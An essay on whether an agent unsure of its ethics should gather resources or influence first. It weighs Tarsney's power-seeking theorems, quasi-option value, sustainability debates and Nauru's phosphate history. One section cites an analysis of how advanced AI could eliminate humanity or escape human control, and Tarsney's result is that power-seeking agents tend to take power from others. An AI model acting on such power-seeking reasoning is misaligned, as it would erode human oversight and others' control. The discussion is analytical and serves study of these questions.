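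### Giving away what nobody wants

Rawls's other answer was that nobody has to accept more than they want. On that reasoning, extra resources can't do any harm, because an undecided person could later give away any they have no use for once they have chosen a view.

This works well for money that a person would otherwise never have had. It even helps Kis's ascetic in one respect. He works hard to have more to give, so a larger income serves his view better. But he objects to keeping the money, and being able to give it away later is no reason for him to keep it until then.

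Being free to refuse wealth is less help to the communalist. She can refuse her share in an individualist society, but that won't give her neighbours who feel bound to help her. As Kis's stories show, those ties also depend on what other people do with their wealth.

Giving money away also changes the world, because the recipients will use it. Suppose the foundation decides that people should leave a region as it is. If it gives its money to a charity that works there, the region will change, so the foundation would have to choose a recipient with other plans or leave the money in the bank. It can do either, so money may still do no harm on this view, but the foundation has to think about who will hold it next.

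Influence is harder to give up, because it consists partly in how other people behave. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. But if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't defer, one of them could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it. On a view that values equal standing, one person's greater influence is therefore objectionable as long as it lasts, even if they plan to give it up.

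Tarsney's theorems also exclude agents who dislike power-seeking in itself. Such an agent might refuse a larger menu of options even if it contained something better. Tarsney thinks that if these agents were included, no goal would be certain to appeal to every agent, as the larger menu is in Proposition 2. Weaker results might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. Someone weighing actual ethical views knows more, and can check whether any view they take seriously condemns holding wealth or ruling over others.

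### A veto or a push

People who don't object to having power can also disagree about which kind of power is greater. Tarsney proves this in Proposition 5, which states that no complete ranking of positions can predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely.

Suppose a council will choose one of four plans for a valley: houses, farms, a nature reserve or a mine. The foundation can have one of two powers. With a veto, it can rule out any one plan, leaving the other three equally likely. With a push, it can raise the chance of any one plan to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

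Someone who would be happy with anything except the mine prefers the veto, because it guarantees an acceptable result, whereas pushing for one of the other plans would leave a one-in-six chance of the mine. Someone who cares only about the reserve prefers the push, because it gives the reserve a one-in-two chance, whereas vetoing a rival plan would give it only one in three. The table shows the best chance of an acceptable result with each power.

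| What the person would accept | With the veto | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except the mine | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only the reserve | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls agents of the first kind "easy to please" and agents of the second kind "hard to please". A randomly generated agent would almost certainly choose the veto if almost all such agents were easy to please, and the push if almost all were hard to please. Both assumptions are compatible with treating all four outcomes alike and ruling out no pattern of goals, so an observer who knows nothing more about the agent can't say which power it is likely to prefer.

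A more refined measure of power doesn't solve the problem. One measure Tarsney considers takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest chance the agent could give to each set, and averages the results. The valley has sixteen such sets, including the empty one, and the average is 31/48, or about 65 percent, for both the veto and the push. The two powers are equal by this measure, but neither person in the table is indifferent between them.

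The result matters to someone who doesn't yet know which ethical view is right. Suppose the foundation must choose a power now but will learn which of the two views is right before using it. If it has a credence of one half in each view, and both views use the same scale, each power has an expected value of two-thirds. If it thinks the easy-to-please view is even slightly more likely, it should take the veto, and if it thinks the other view is more likely, it should take the push. The better way for it to stay flexible therefore depends on its present beliefs about ethics.

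Other goals call for other kinds of power. If an agent thinks most outcomes are about equally good, with a few outliers, it will want to influence the chances of those outliers. If it thinks about half the outcomes are good and half are bad, it will want to make sure it gets a good one, and won't care much which.

### Views with and without a ceiling

Ethical views also differ in how much they would gain from further resources. The economist Anthony de Jasay raises this issue about Rawls in *Egalitarianism as Prudence*. Rawls assumed that people behind the veil of ignorance would care very little about gaining more than a guaranteed minimum and would find anything below it unacceptable. De Jasay compares a plan of life, understood in this way, to climbing Piz Palu, with primary goods as the boots. A climber can't reach the summit without boots but doesn't need a second pair.

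De Jasay doesn't think this account makes sense for most lives. It would make success all or nothing, as salvation is for a saint, whereas Rawls himself described a life plan as many smaller plans that people can fulfil separately. De Jasay thinks the need for primary goods is intense below a certain level and weaker above it, but never disappears.

In the original example, the foundation's option value grew with its money because both views valued each unit equally. Suppose instead that saving the threatened species costs 60 units, each worth 1, and that further money is worth nothing on the view that species matter. Spending on poverty might have a similar ceiling, perhaps because the region has only so many poor households. With equal credence in the two views, the option value is as follows.

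| Units held | Neither view has a ceiling | Only the species view has a ceiling | Both views have a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 120 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

If both views have a ceiling, a foundation with 120 units can satisfy both, so it gains nothing by finding out which is right. If only the species view has a ceiling, the option value stops growing at 60 units. More money is still useful, but only because the foundation may decide that it ought to relieve poverty. The case for gathering more than 60 units then depends on the poverty view alone, even though it started from uncertainty between the two views.

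Thorstad observes that most people sometimes pursue money and other kinds of power, but very few seek total and permanent control over humanity. Other things may also restrain them, but most people seem to need only moderate means to achieve their aims.

At a much larger scale, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines the idea that moral value has an upper limit. It describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion very happy people live in freedom and peace, with little suffering among animals and other beings. Intuitively, this future has at least a large fraction of the value of the best possible one. Hardly anyone would trade it for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better. If that intuition is right, a civilisation needs only a tiny part of the universe's resources to do nearly as well as possible. On views with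 no limit, such as a utilitarianism that adds up everyone's wellbeing, each further galaxy is worth about as much as the last.

Forethought describes a similar difference within individuals. The satisfaction people get from each extra dollar spent on themselves tends to fall quickly, while for moral causes it may fall slowly or not at all. With enough wealth, even someone who cares only a little about morality would spend most of it on moral causes. Very large fortunes would therefore go towards aims that stay satisfying however much is spent on them, but those aims might not be good. A person might want to build endless temples to a favourite god, or to collect galaxies as a hobby.

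A ceiling on value isn't always a reason to stop, however. If the limit applies to the total value in the universe, and very many beings already exist elsewhere, any one agent can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so a second hundred units would add nearly as much value as the first. Someone with a bounded view would then act much like someone with an unbounded one, though with more concern about losses. Forethought considers this a weakness of bounded views, because it seems absurd that the welfare of distant aliens should affect what people ought to do today.

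Forethought also argues that badness has no limit, even if goodness does. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it nearly ten times better. But if the solar system's resources supported a huge population in excruciating pain, a population ten times larger would seem many times worse. An agent that accepts a ceiling on goodness could therefore have all it needs to create a good society and still have a use for more wealth or influence, if these could prevent more suffering.

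## The view that gains must be set against the options they destroy

A third position accepts that resources hold option value, but subtracts the options lost in acquiring them. More wealth may prevent more suffering, but on this view people can become richer and still have worse choices than they started with. The foundation in the example began with 100 units of money, and the option value of 50 was calculated without considering how it got that money.

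### Forests and a ring road

The economic theory behind this position dates from 1974 and grew out of concern about losing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution had treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They considered wild land that could be developed but never restored. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

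Suppose planners think a forest has an even chance of being worth 200 or nothing, because nobody has studied what lives there. A road through it would be worth 110, and they could build it this year or next. The forest is worth 100 on average, so the road looks better by 10. But if biologists will finish a survey within the year, the planners can wait for the results, then keep the forest if it is worth 200 and build the road if it is worth nothing. This plan is worth 155 on average, 45 more than committing to the road now.

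### The two-period model

The model has two periods, the present and the future. In each one, the owner of a piece of wild land can develop it or leave it alone. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set the model out in a notation that Hanemann had devised to make it clearer. It has three main assumptions:

1. Development is irreversible, so land that the owner develops in the first period stays developed in the second.
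2. The owner knows the benefits in the first period but not in the second, when they depend on an unknown quantity, θ. This could be the medical value of a plant that grows there.
3. The owner will learn θ before making the second decision.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the owner does best by developing all of the land or none of it. They further assume that the owner will learn θ whether or not the land has been developed.

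B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second. The number in brackets is 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land, and E means the average over the possible values of θ.

| What the owner does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develops now | B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] |
| Waits, learns θ, then chooses | B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] |
| Waits, but fixes the second choice in advance | B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} |

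The quasi-option value is the second row minus the third:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

For the forest and the road, this is 155 − 110 = 45. The figure cannot be negative, because an owner who learns θ can still do whatever they would have done without learning it. It is zero if the same choice is best for every value of θ.

If development looks like the better use of the land in the second period, the owner should develop now only when the extra first-period benefit exceeds the quasi-option value. In the example, building the road now has to bring at least 45 more this year than keeping the forest would.

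Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of corn that researchers found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several viruses that attack corn, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Developing the land would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would, up to a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefit was then $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion.

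Development therefore looked about four times as good as preservation, but this was no reason to develop at once, since the owner could still develop the land in the second period and get the same future benefit. Developing in the first period was justified only if the extra benefit of doing so exceeded $0.328 billion. The figures depend on assumed probabilities, so they illustrate the method and don't show what the land was worth.

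### What the result does and does not forbid

An irreversible action can still be right in this model. If the road would bring 60 more than the forest in its first year, building it at once would be worth 170 and waiting would be worth 155. The planners should then build now, even though the quasi-option value is still 45.

The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the profitable road example, the net benefit of waiting is −15.

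In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Planners who are going to build the profitable road anyway would pay nothing for the survey, because it would arrive too late to affect their choice. The figure of 45 is what the survey would be worth to them if they waited.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, distinguishes this value from a "quasi-option tax", a charge on development that would lead an owner who ignores the chance of learning to make the right decision. The two can be equal in the simple model, but they differ when owners can develop part of the land and each further acre brings a smaller benefit. Graham-Tomasi proves that in this case too, owners who expect to learn more should develop no more land now than owners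 who don't, and usually less.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly constructed analysis, not an input to it, so it isn't an additional benefit of the forest. If the planners have already valued waiting at 155, adding a quasi-option value of 45 would count the same advantage twice.

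### Draining a wetland

The same reasoning applies if the foundation has to drain a wetland to earn its 100 units. On view A, which is about poverty, the wetland has no value. On view B, which is about wild species, it is worth 120. As before, the foundation has a credence of one half in each view, and a unit of money is worth 1 if it goes to the right cause.

| What the foundation does | Worth if A is right | Worth if B is right | Expected worth |
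|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wetland alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drains now and spends at once on poverty | 100 | −120 | −10 |
| Drains now and chooses the cause later | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Learns first and drains only if A is right | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If B is right, draining now and choosing later earns 100 units for species but destroys a wetland worth 120, a net loss of 20. This assumes that the money can't help species at better than its usual rate, for instance by replacing the wetland.

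Once the foundation has drained the wetland, the option value of the money is still 50, because keeping it until the answer arrives is worth 40 and spending it at once is worth −10. The argument for gathering first is right about that, and gathering first is also better than never draining the wetland. But learning first is worth 50, which is 10 more than gathering first, so the quasi-option value is 10.

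In the last two rows, the foundation learns which view is right before it spends any money, but in only one of them does it learn this before deciding about the wetland. If B is right, the foundation that learns before deciding ends up with no money and an intact wetland, which is better by 20 than having 100 units to spend on species and no wetland.

The size of the loss on view B determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

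| Worth of the wetland on view B | Drain now, choose the cause later | Learn first | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 120 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 160 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 240 | −20 | 50 | 50 |

When the wetland is worth 80, the foundation would drain it on either view, because 100 units would do more for species than the wetland does. Nothing it could learn would change that decision, so it may as well gather first. When the wetland is worth more than 200, gathering first is worse than leaving the wetland alone. The quasi-option value stays at 50, because a foundation that had to decide in advance would not drain and would get nothing.

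The quasi-option value also depends on the foundation's credences. If the wetland is worth 120 on view B but the foundation is 90 percent confident in view A, draining now is worth 88 and learning first is worth 90. The quasi-option value is then only 2, so any gain above 2 from acting early would justify draining now.

The quality of the information the foundation will receive also affects the answer. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argues that the better the information people expect, the more reason they have to stay flexible now. Suppose again that the credences are equal, and that the foundation will rely on a study for both decisions. If the study points to the right view nine times in ten, the quasi-option value is 9. If it points to the right view three times in four, the value is 7.5.

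There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD handbook describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same is true in the wetland example, where if the wetland is worth 80 on view B instead of 120, draining now is worth 20 more, which is twice the original quasi-option value.

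A study of Clear Lake in Iowa points the other way. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people what they would pay to improve the water now, when they could instead wait a year and learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. The option to wait was worth more than 75 percent of the total they would pay, though the OECD handbook notes that the sample was small.

### The dispute about financial options

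Other economists reached a similar idea by studying business investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm that could build a factory to someone holding a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the loss of the option as a cost of building.

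Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same concept as quasi-option value. Fisher put the benefits of developing land into their equations and got the formula from the two-period model. Fisher reconciled the two interpretations, as the value of postponing a decision and as the value of learning more about it, by pointing out that postponing and learning are valuable only together. If the concepts are equivalent, environmental economists can use the large body of results about financial options.

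According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that Fisher's argument relied partly on a faulty inequality and that the two values are equal only in special cases. Fisher conceded the point. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, also treats the two values as separate concepts.

The 2015 paper shows the difference with an example from Dixit and Pindyck. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either 100 or 300, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth 600. Waiting and building only if the price rises is worth 773. Committing now to build next year, whatever the price, is worth 545.

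Dixit and Pindyck subtract the value of the best plan without the option to wait from the value of the best plan with it, which gives 773 − 600 = 173. Quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting and learning and the value of waiting without learning, which is about 227. The two figures differ by the profit the firm would lose by building a year late.

For the foundation, both measures are 10, because it loses nothing by draining the wetland later. Suppose draining at once would earn 6 extra units. Draining now would be worth 46 and learning first would still be worth 50, so by Dixit and Pindyck's measure the option to wait would be worth 4. The quasi-option value would still be 10, since early draining must earn that much extra before it becomes the better choice. With 12 extra units, the foundation should drain now, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure would fall to zero.

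The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work compared with the other measure. Either measure leads to the right decision if the foundation uses it correctly. But quasi-option value shows more directly how much an early gain must be worth to justify destroying something before the foundation knows whether it matters.

### When the irreversible step is the lesson

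The model assumes that the owner learns θ with or without development. Freeman and, independently in the same year, Miller and Lad pointed out that this is sometimes false. Fisher and Hanemann's example is an oil company that doesn't know whether the rocks off California contain enough oil to be worth extracting. It can find out by drilling exploratory wells, which is already development. When people can learn only by taking an irreversible step, the case for taking at least part of that step is stronger.

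Fisher and Hanemann doubt that learning depends on development in many environmental decisions. The main uncertainty is usually about the value of what development would destroy, and people learn about that by studying what is there. Biologists can test a plant for medical uses without clearing its habitat. In their view, whether learning depends on development, and how much development it takes, are questions of fact.

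Suppose the foundation could find out which view is right only by draining the wetland. Leaving the wetland alone would then be worth 0 and draining it 40, so the foundation should drain it. But if draining a tenth of the wetland were enough to learn the answer, the foundation should start with that tenth. If A is right, it drains the rest and gets 100. If B is right, it stops, having gained 10 units for species and destroyed wetland worth 12. The expected worth is 49, almost as much as if it could learn the answer without draining anything.

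This exception gives some support to the advice to gather resources first, because a foundation with no money can't pay researchers to study ethics. But it supports gathering only as much as the study costs. If the research costs 10 units, the exception gives the foundation no reason to drain enough wetland to gain 100.

### Comparing flexibility

Draining a wetland clearly destroys options, but most actions are harder to classify. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. An action is more reversible the more its effects would fade if people stopped supporting them, and the more people could undo them if they tried. In a similar example from Graham-Tomasi (1993), loggers who clear a tropical forest may destroy it, whereas loggers who lift out timber by helicopter can leave much of it standing.

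Graham-Tomasi also gives a precise test. One choice preserves options better than another if, whatever happens in the meantime, it leaves a person every later choice the other would, and possibly more. If the foundation leaves the wetland alone this year, it can still drain or keep it next year, whereas draining it now rules out keeping it. So as long as draining would earn as much next year, the foundation has more options if it waits than if it takes the money now.

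A second definition takes account of costs. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, a person can reach at least as many new positions from the first. By this standard, draining a wetland would be a small loss of flexibility if the foundation could restore it for 5 units, and a large one if restoring it would cost 500.

These tests compare one position with another, so they don't treat money as flexible in itself. A foundation may gain options by selling shares but lose options by draining a wetland, even if it ends up with the same bank balance either way.

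### When more options cannot hurt

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state the conditions under which gaining resources can only help. This is part of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, their analysis of how advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Like Tarsney's first proposition, their result concerns an agent that gains options and loses none. The agent's best expected result can't get worse, though it may not improve, as long as its surroundings and objective stay the same and every course of action it had before remains available with the same value and at no extra cost. This doesn't show that a real agent would use the new options well.

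An unexpected gift of money comes close to meeting these conditions, but money that people have to work for usually doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that acquiring resources can take time, change the environment and provoke responses that reduce their value.

Each of these can affect the foundation even if it destroys no wetland. In the earlier example, a foundation lost time by spending ten years raising a large grant. If the foundation buys land for a future nature reserve or housing project, it may raise the price of the land it still needs. If it accepts 50 units from a mining company, it will have 150 units instead of 100, but villages that used to trust it may refuse to work with it. If each unit then achieves only 60 percent of what it did before, the 150 units will achieve only as much as 90 did. The foundation can still make the same grants as before, but they achieve less.

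### Rivals

Influence provokes responses more readily than money because one person's influence often comes at another's expense, as when friends disagree about a pizza. Tarsney concludes that in such cases an agent that seeks power will also try, at least to some extent, to take it from others, but leaves open exactly when this happens.

Some of the options that disappear therefore belong to other people. If the foundation gains a veto over plans for a valley, the residents can no longer adopt a plan it opposes. A calculation that counts only the foundation's options will show a pure gain. But on an ethical view that values people's control over where they live, the foundation has destroyed something, just as it did on view B when it drained the wetland.

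Rivals can also cancel a gain by copying it. Suppose two foundations with opposing plans for the valley each have 100 units, and each spends 30 on lobbying the council. If their efforts balance, neither gains influence, and each has 70 units left, so the option value of its money falls from 50 to 35. Each may have had good reason to lobby, since it would have lost influence if only the other had lobbied.

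*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) describes this kind of resistance in politics. Ngo was working at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, for people trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. Examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and recruiting students. Ngo thinks that people working on AI safety do this more than most advocacy groups, partly because they focus on consequences and feel that time is short. Ngo gives reasons for this comparison but no measurements, though the argument about resistance does not depend on it.

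Ngo argues that societies have strong defences against groups that seem to be gathering power. People often ignore a group's stated motives and judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power. Ngo thinks this is sensible because people who want power can usually find a good argument for having it. Ngo's examples of backlash include public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the growth of a movement to speed up AI development.

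The resulting hostility can also make it harder to learn. According to Ngo, damage to a group's reputation builds up and contributes to a tribal attitude that gets in the way of finding the truth. That would lower the option value of whatever the group has gathered. The foundation's 100 units were worth 90 when its study pointed to the right view nine times in ten. If it raises another 10 units but the quarrel makes its study right only three times in four, its 110 units are worth 82.5. It would need 120 units to get back to 90.

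Ngo doesn't advise giving up influence altogether. Groups have to seek some power to get anything done, and people easily overestimate the harm from bad publicity, when avoiding it often does more harm. Ngo recommends work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power, because this is less likely to look like a bid for control. Ngo also warns against believing that one must ensure a good outcome, because people who believe this try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek still more control.

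A reader who later reassessed the post gave it little value as a guide to action. They thought Ngo and many others had greatly underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation once AI safety becomes a prominent political issue, at least in the United States without electoral reform. If that is right, a group would face some hostility even if it held back, so it should count only the extra resistance its own gains provoke against gathering influence.

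Undecided agents may find this resistance especially hard to avoid. A foundation committed to malaria nets can publish its plans and let others check that it follows them. One that gathers influence first and chooses its ethics later can't say what it will do with that influence, so people who strongly oppose one of the views it might adopt have a reason to resist it now.

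## Whether what is lost can be bought back

The wetland example assumed that the foundation could still use money to help wild species after draining the wetland. On view B, the foundation lost 120 units and gained 100 to spend on species, so the money made up for most of the damage. If money can't do that, the foundation has fewer options than we would infer from its bank balance. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can replace the nature they use up, and philosophers have asked much the same about friendship, honour and trust.

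### Built wealth for lost nature

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow found that a society that depends on an exhaustible resource, such as oil, could keep consuming the same amount for ever if it built up enough machines, buildings and other capital to replace the shrinking resource. In his model, this also requires capital to contribute more to output than the resource does. John Hartwick's 1977 rule for doing this is that a society should invest all of its resource rents, which are the income from a resource after the cost of extracting it.

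Economists call this standard weak sustainability. McDaniel and Gowdy (2000) explain in *Paradise for Sale* that under this standard, a society may exchange one kind of capital for another but may not run down the total. A country may fell a rainforest and sell the timber if it invests enough, say in a chainsaw factory, to replace what the forest would have contributed to the economy. McDaniel and Gowdy criticize the idea, but their account of it matches Hartwick's rule.

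In a 1992 lecture, Solow accepted that people might want to preserve Yosemite for its own sake. He applied his claim only to ordinary resources, which people value for what they do. The claim therefore doesn't cover much of what matters on view B, where a species is worth protecting even if nobody has a use for it.

Herman Daly, an ecological economist, objected to weak sustainability even for useful resources. He argued that nature and built capital mostly work together, so more of one can't make up for less of the other. Extra fishing boats don't help once the number of fish limits the catch. Under strong sustainability, a society therefore has to maintain its natural capital separately. McDaniel and Gowdy give the usual rules, which are that people should harvest renewable resources no faster than they grow back, produce no more waste than nature can absorb, and use up minerals and fuels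 no faster than they find substitutes.

Eric Neumayer compared the two positions in *Weak versus Strong Sustainability* (first published in 1999) and concluded that science can't prove either, because both depend on what future people will invent and want. He still thought there was a good case for protecting the climate, the ozone layer and biodiversity, because losing them could be both irreversible and very costly.

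### How much money makes up for a loss

Part of the dispute is about a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a person's wellbeing is

(½xᵖ + ½nᵖ)^(1/p),

where x is the amount of goods they buy, n is the amount of nature's services they enjoy, and p is 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity is σ. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of x times n.) The person starts with 100 units of each. The table shows how many units of bought goods they would need to be as well off as before if they lost half or all of nature's services.

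| Elasticity (σ) | After losing half | After losing all |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 167 | 400 |
| 1.28 | about 180 | more than 2,000 |
| 1 | 200 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Moritz Drupp, an environmental economist, estimated in 2018 that the elasticity averaged about 2. His model includes a minimum level of nature's services that people can't do without, so the elasticity falls as those services become scarcer. In a study first circulated in 2023, Drupp, Zachary Turk, Ben Groom and Jonas Heckenhahn combined hundreds of estimates of what people would pay to protect nature. They found that when income rises by 1 percent, people are willing to pay about 0.78 percent more, which implies an elasticity of about 1.28 under the formula above.

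At either estimate, a rich person could be compensated for losing half of nature's services. For the loss of all of them, the small difference between 2 and 1.28 changes the compensation needed by a factor of more than five. The surveys behind these figures mostly cover modest changes, such as a cleaner river, so they provide little evidence about near-total losses.

In *Science* in 2024, Drupp and other economists criticised governments for assuming that nature's services will be worth no more in the future than they are now. They calculated that accounting for rising incomes would raise the value of those services over a hundred years by more than 130 percent, and that also accounting for the decline of species would raise it by more than 180 percent.

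Someone who follows the advice to gather first, and saves money while ecosystems shrink, is saving for something that is getting more expensive. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the 0.78 figure is right, an unchanging stock of nature's services becomes about 1.6 percent more valuable each year relative to other goods, and twice as valuable in about 45 years. Savings that earn less than 1.6 percent a year after inflation can make up for slightly less of the loss each year, and the problem is worse if the stock is declining.

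### Nauru

The best-known test of weak sustainability is Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres. It officially took back its traditional name, Naoero, in July 2026 (FBC News, *Tiny Pacific island nation Nauru reclaims traditional name 'Naoero'*, 2026). Most of the island was phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser, and miners have been removing it for more than a century.

Much of the damage came before Nauruans had any say. Germany ruled the island when mining began, and Australia later ran it on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. Nazzal (2005), in *Nauru*, records a Nauruan song from 1910 in which the singer expects to have nowhere to go once the phosphate has been shipped away. Miners took about 34 million tons during the decades of Australian administration. McDaniel and Gowdy report that Nauruans received 2 percent of the revenue in 1948, directly or through trust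 funds. By independence in 1968, mining had ruined more than a third of the island.

The new republic took over the mines and continued mining. Hughes, in *From Riches to Rags* (2004), counts 43 million tonnes of exports between 1968 and 2001. Prices peaked in 1975, and Hughes puts that year's income at $50,000 per person, second only to Saudi Arabia's. Howes and Surandiran (2021), in *Nauru*, treat this figure as Australian dollars. Nauruans paid no taxes, and the government provided most services free or cheaply.

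Nauru's leaders knew the phosphate would run out, and they put money into trust funds to replace it. The funds bought office buildings and hotels abroad, and Nauru also invested in an airline, a brewery in the Solomon Islands and a musical in London. The main trust was worth A$1.3 billion in 1990 and A$0.3 billion in 2004, according to Howes and Surandiran. By then the government was deep in debt. Hughes estimated the community's net assets at $30 million at most.

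Gowdy and McDaniel (1999), in *The physical destruction of Nauru*, presented the island as an example of weak sustainability. Gowdy and Krall (2009) developed the point in *The Fate of Nauru and the Global Financial Meltdown*, arguing that by the standard economic model Nauruans were right to continue mining after independence, since they were saving over 20 percent of their phosphate income. They still lost both the money and the environment.

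Whether 20 percent was enough depends on the return. Hartwick's rule would have required Nauru to invest everything left after the costs of mining, but a small country that can invest abroad may not need to save that much. With thirty years of steady income and a return of 5 percent after inflation, saving 23 percent would have built a fund whose interest could replace the other 77 percent forever. A fund built by saving 20 percent would have replaced about five-sixths of Nauru's usual spending. But the income wasn't steady, and phosphate exports in the 1990s were worth little more than a fifth of what they had been in the 1970s.

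Hughes, who had helped with Nauru's early financial planning, blamed mismanagement. If Nauru had spent 30 percent of its phosphate earnings on production and 20 percent on consumption, and invested the rest at 7 percent, it would have had more than $8 billion, or nearly $4 million for a family of five. Hughes thought the underlying mistake was putting the money into communal funds instead of paying it to landowners. But Baines writes in *The Political Economy of Transitioning to a Green Economy in Nauru* that neighbouring Tuvalu's communal fund had operated successfully for 25 years. It had professional managers, outside auditors and an advisory board with members chosen by its donors.

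Mismanagement explains why the money disappeared, but the years when Nauru was still rich are better evidence of whether money could have replaced the island. Men's reported life expectancy from 1976 to 1981 was below 50, lower than in any other Pacific island group. McDaniel and Gowdy attribute this partly to car accidents, and describe very high rates of diabetes and obesity after imported food replaced fish and coconuts. Nauruans had bought houses, cars and medical care, but not a healthy way of life to replace the old one. Mining wasn't the only cause of the loss, because the Japanese army deported 1,200 Nauruans during the Second World War and about a third or more of them died, which greatly harmed the traditional culture.

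Nauru also had money specifically for repairing the land. In 1993 Australia settled a lawsuit over the earlier mining by paying A$57 million in cash and promising A$50 million over twenty years for rehabilitation. The payments ended in 2013. Eleven years later, *The United Nations Micronesia Nauru National Study 2024/25* (Abe and Freeman, 2024) still described more than 80 percent of the landscape as uninhabitable. A larger sum, better spent, might have repaired more of the damage, but not all of it. McDaniel and Gowdy estimate that the mined plateau would need more than a thousand years to recover much of its diversity naturally, and most of the island's native plant species are already gone.

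The island's finances recovered better than its land. Gowdy and Krall had thought it certain that the population would have to move, but *Nauru's remarkable recent economic success* (Howes 2026) reports that national income per person grew by an average of 4.9 percent a year between 2009 and 2024. This growth came from fishing licences, aid and, above all, the centre where Australia sends asylum seekers, with hardly any from the old phosphate money. On some ethical views, earning income from the centre is a further loss. Nauru still has the lowest life expectancy of the Pacific island countries.

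In November 2015 Nauru set up a new trust fund, to which Australia, Taiwan and New Zealand also contribute. The Intergenerational Trust Fund's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives its net assets as A$351 million in June 2024. PINA's *Naoero’s intergenerational fund crosses $500m milestone* (2026) reports that the fund had passed A$500 million by September 2026, already exceeding its 2035 target. Even before allowing for inflation, A$500 million is less than two-fifths of what the old trust held in 1990.

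### Things that change when someone pays for them

Nobody can sell Nauru a new native forest because none exists. Other things can't be bought because payment turns them into something else. Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) gives friendship and the Nobel Prize as examples. A person who hires a companion or buys a laureate's medal at auction doesn't get a friend or the honour of having won. But a kidney works just as well after a sale, whatever may be wrong with selling it. A wedding speech falls in between, because the best man can buy one but it would mean less to the couple if they found out.

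Elizabeth Anderson's explanation in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) is that people value things in different ways. They use some things, and they love, respect or admire others. A market suits things that people use, because buyer and seller owe each other nothing once the sale is over. Friends owe each other something, and a favour between them expresses that. If one friend insists on paying the going rate, the favour becomes a service and no longer expresses what they owe each other.

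Some evidence suggests that payment can do lasting damage. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which started fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, parents kept collecting late at the higher rate, perhaps because they had come to think of lateness as something they could buy. The study followed them for only a few weeks after the fine ended, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

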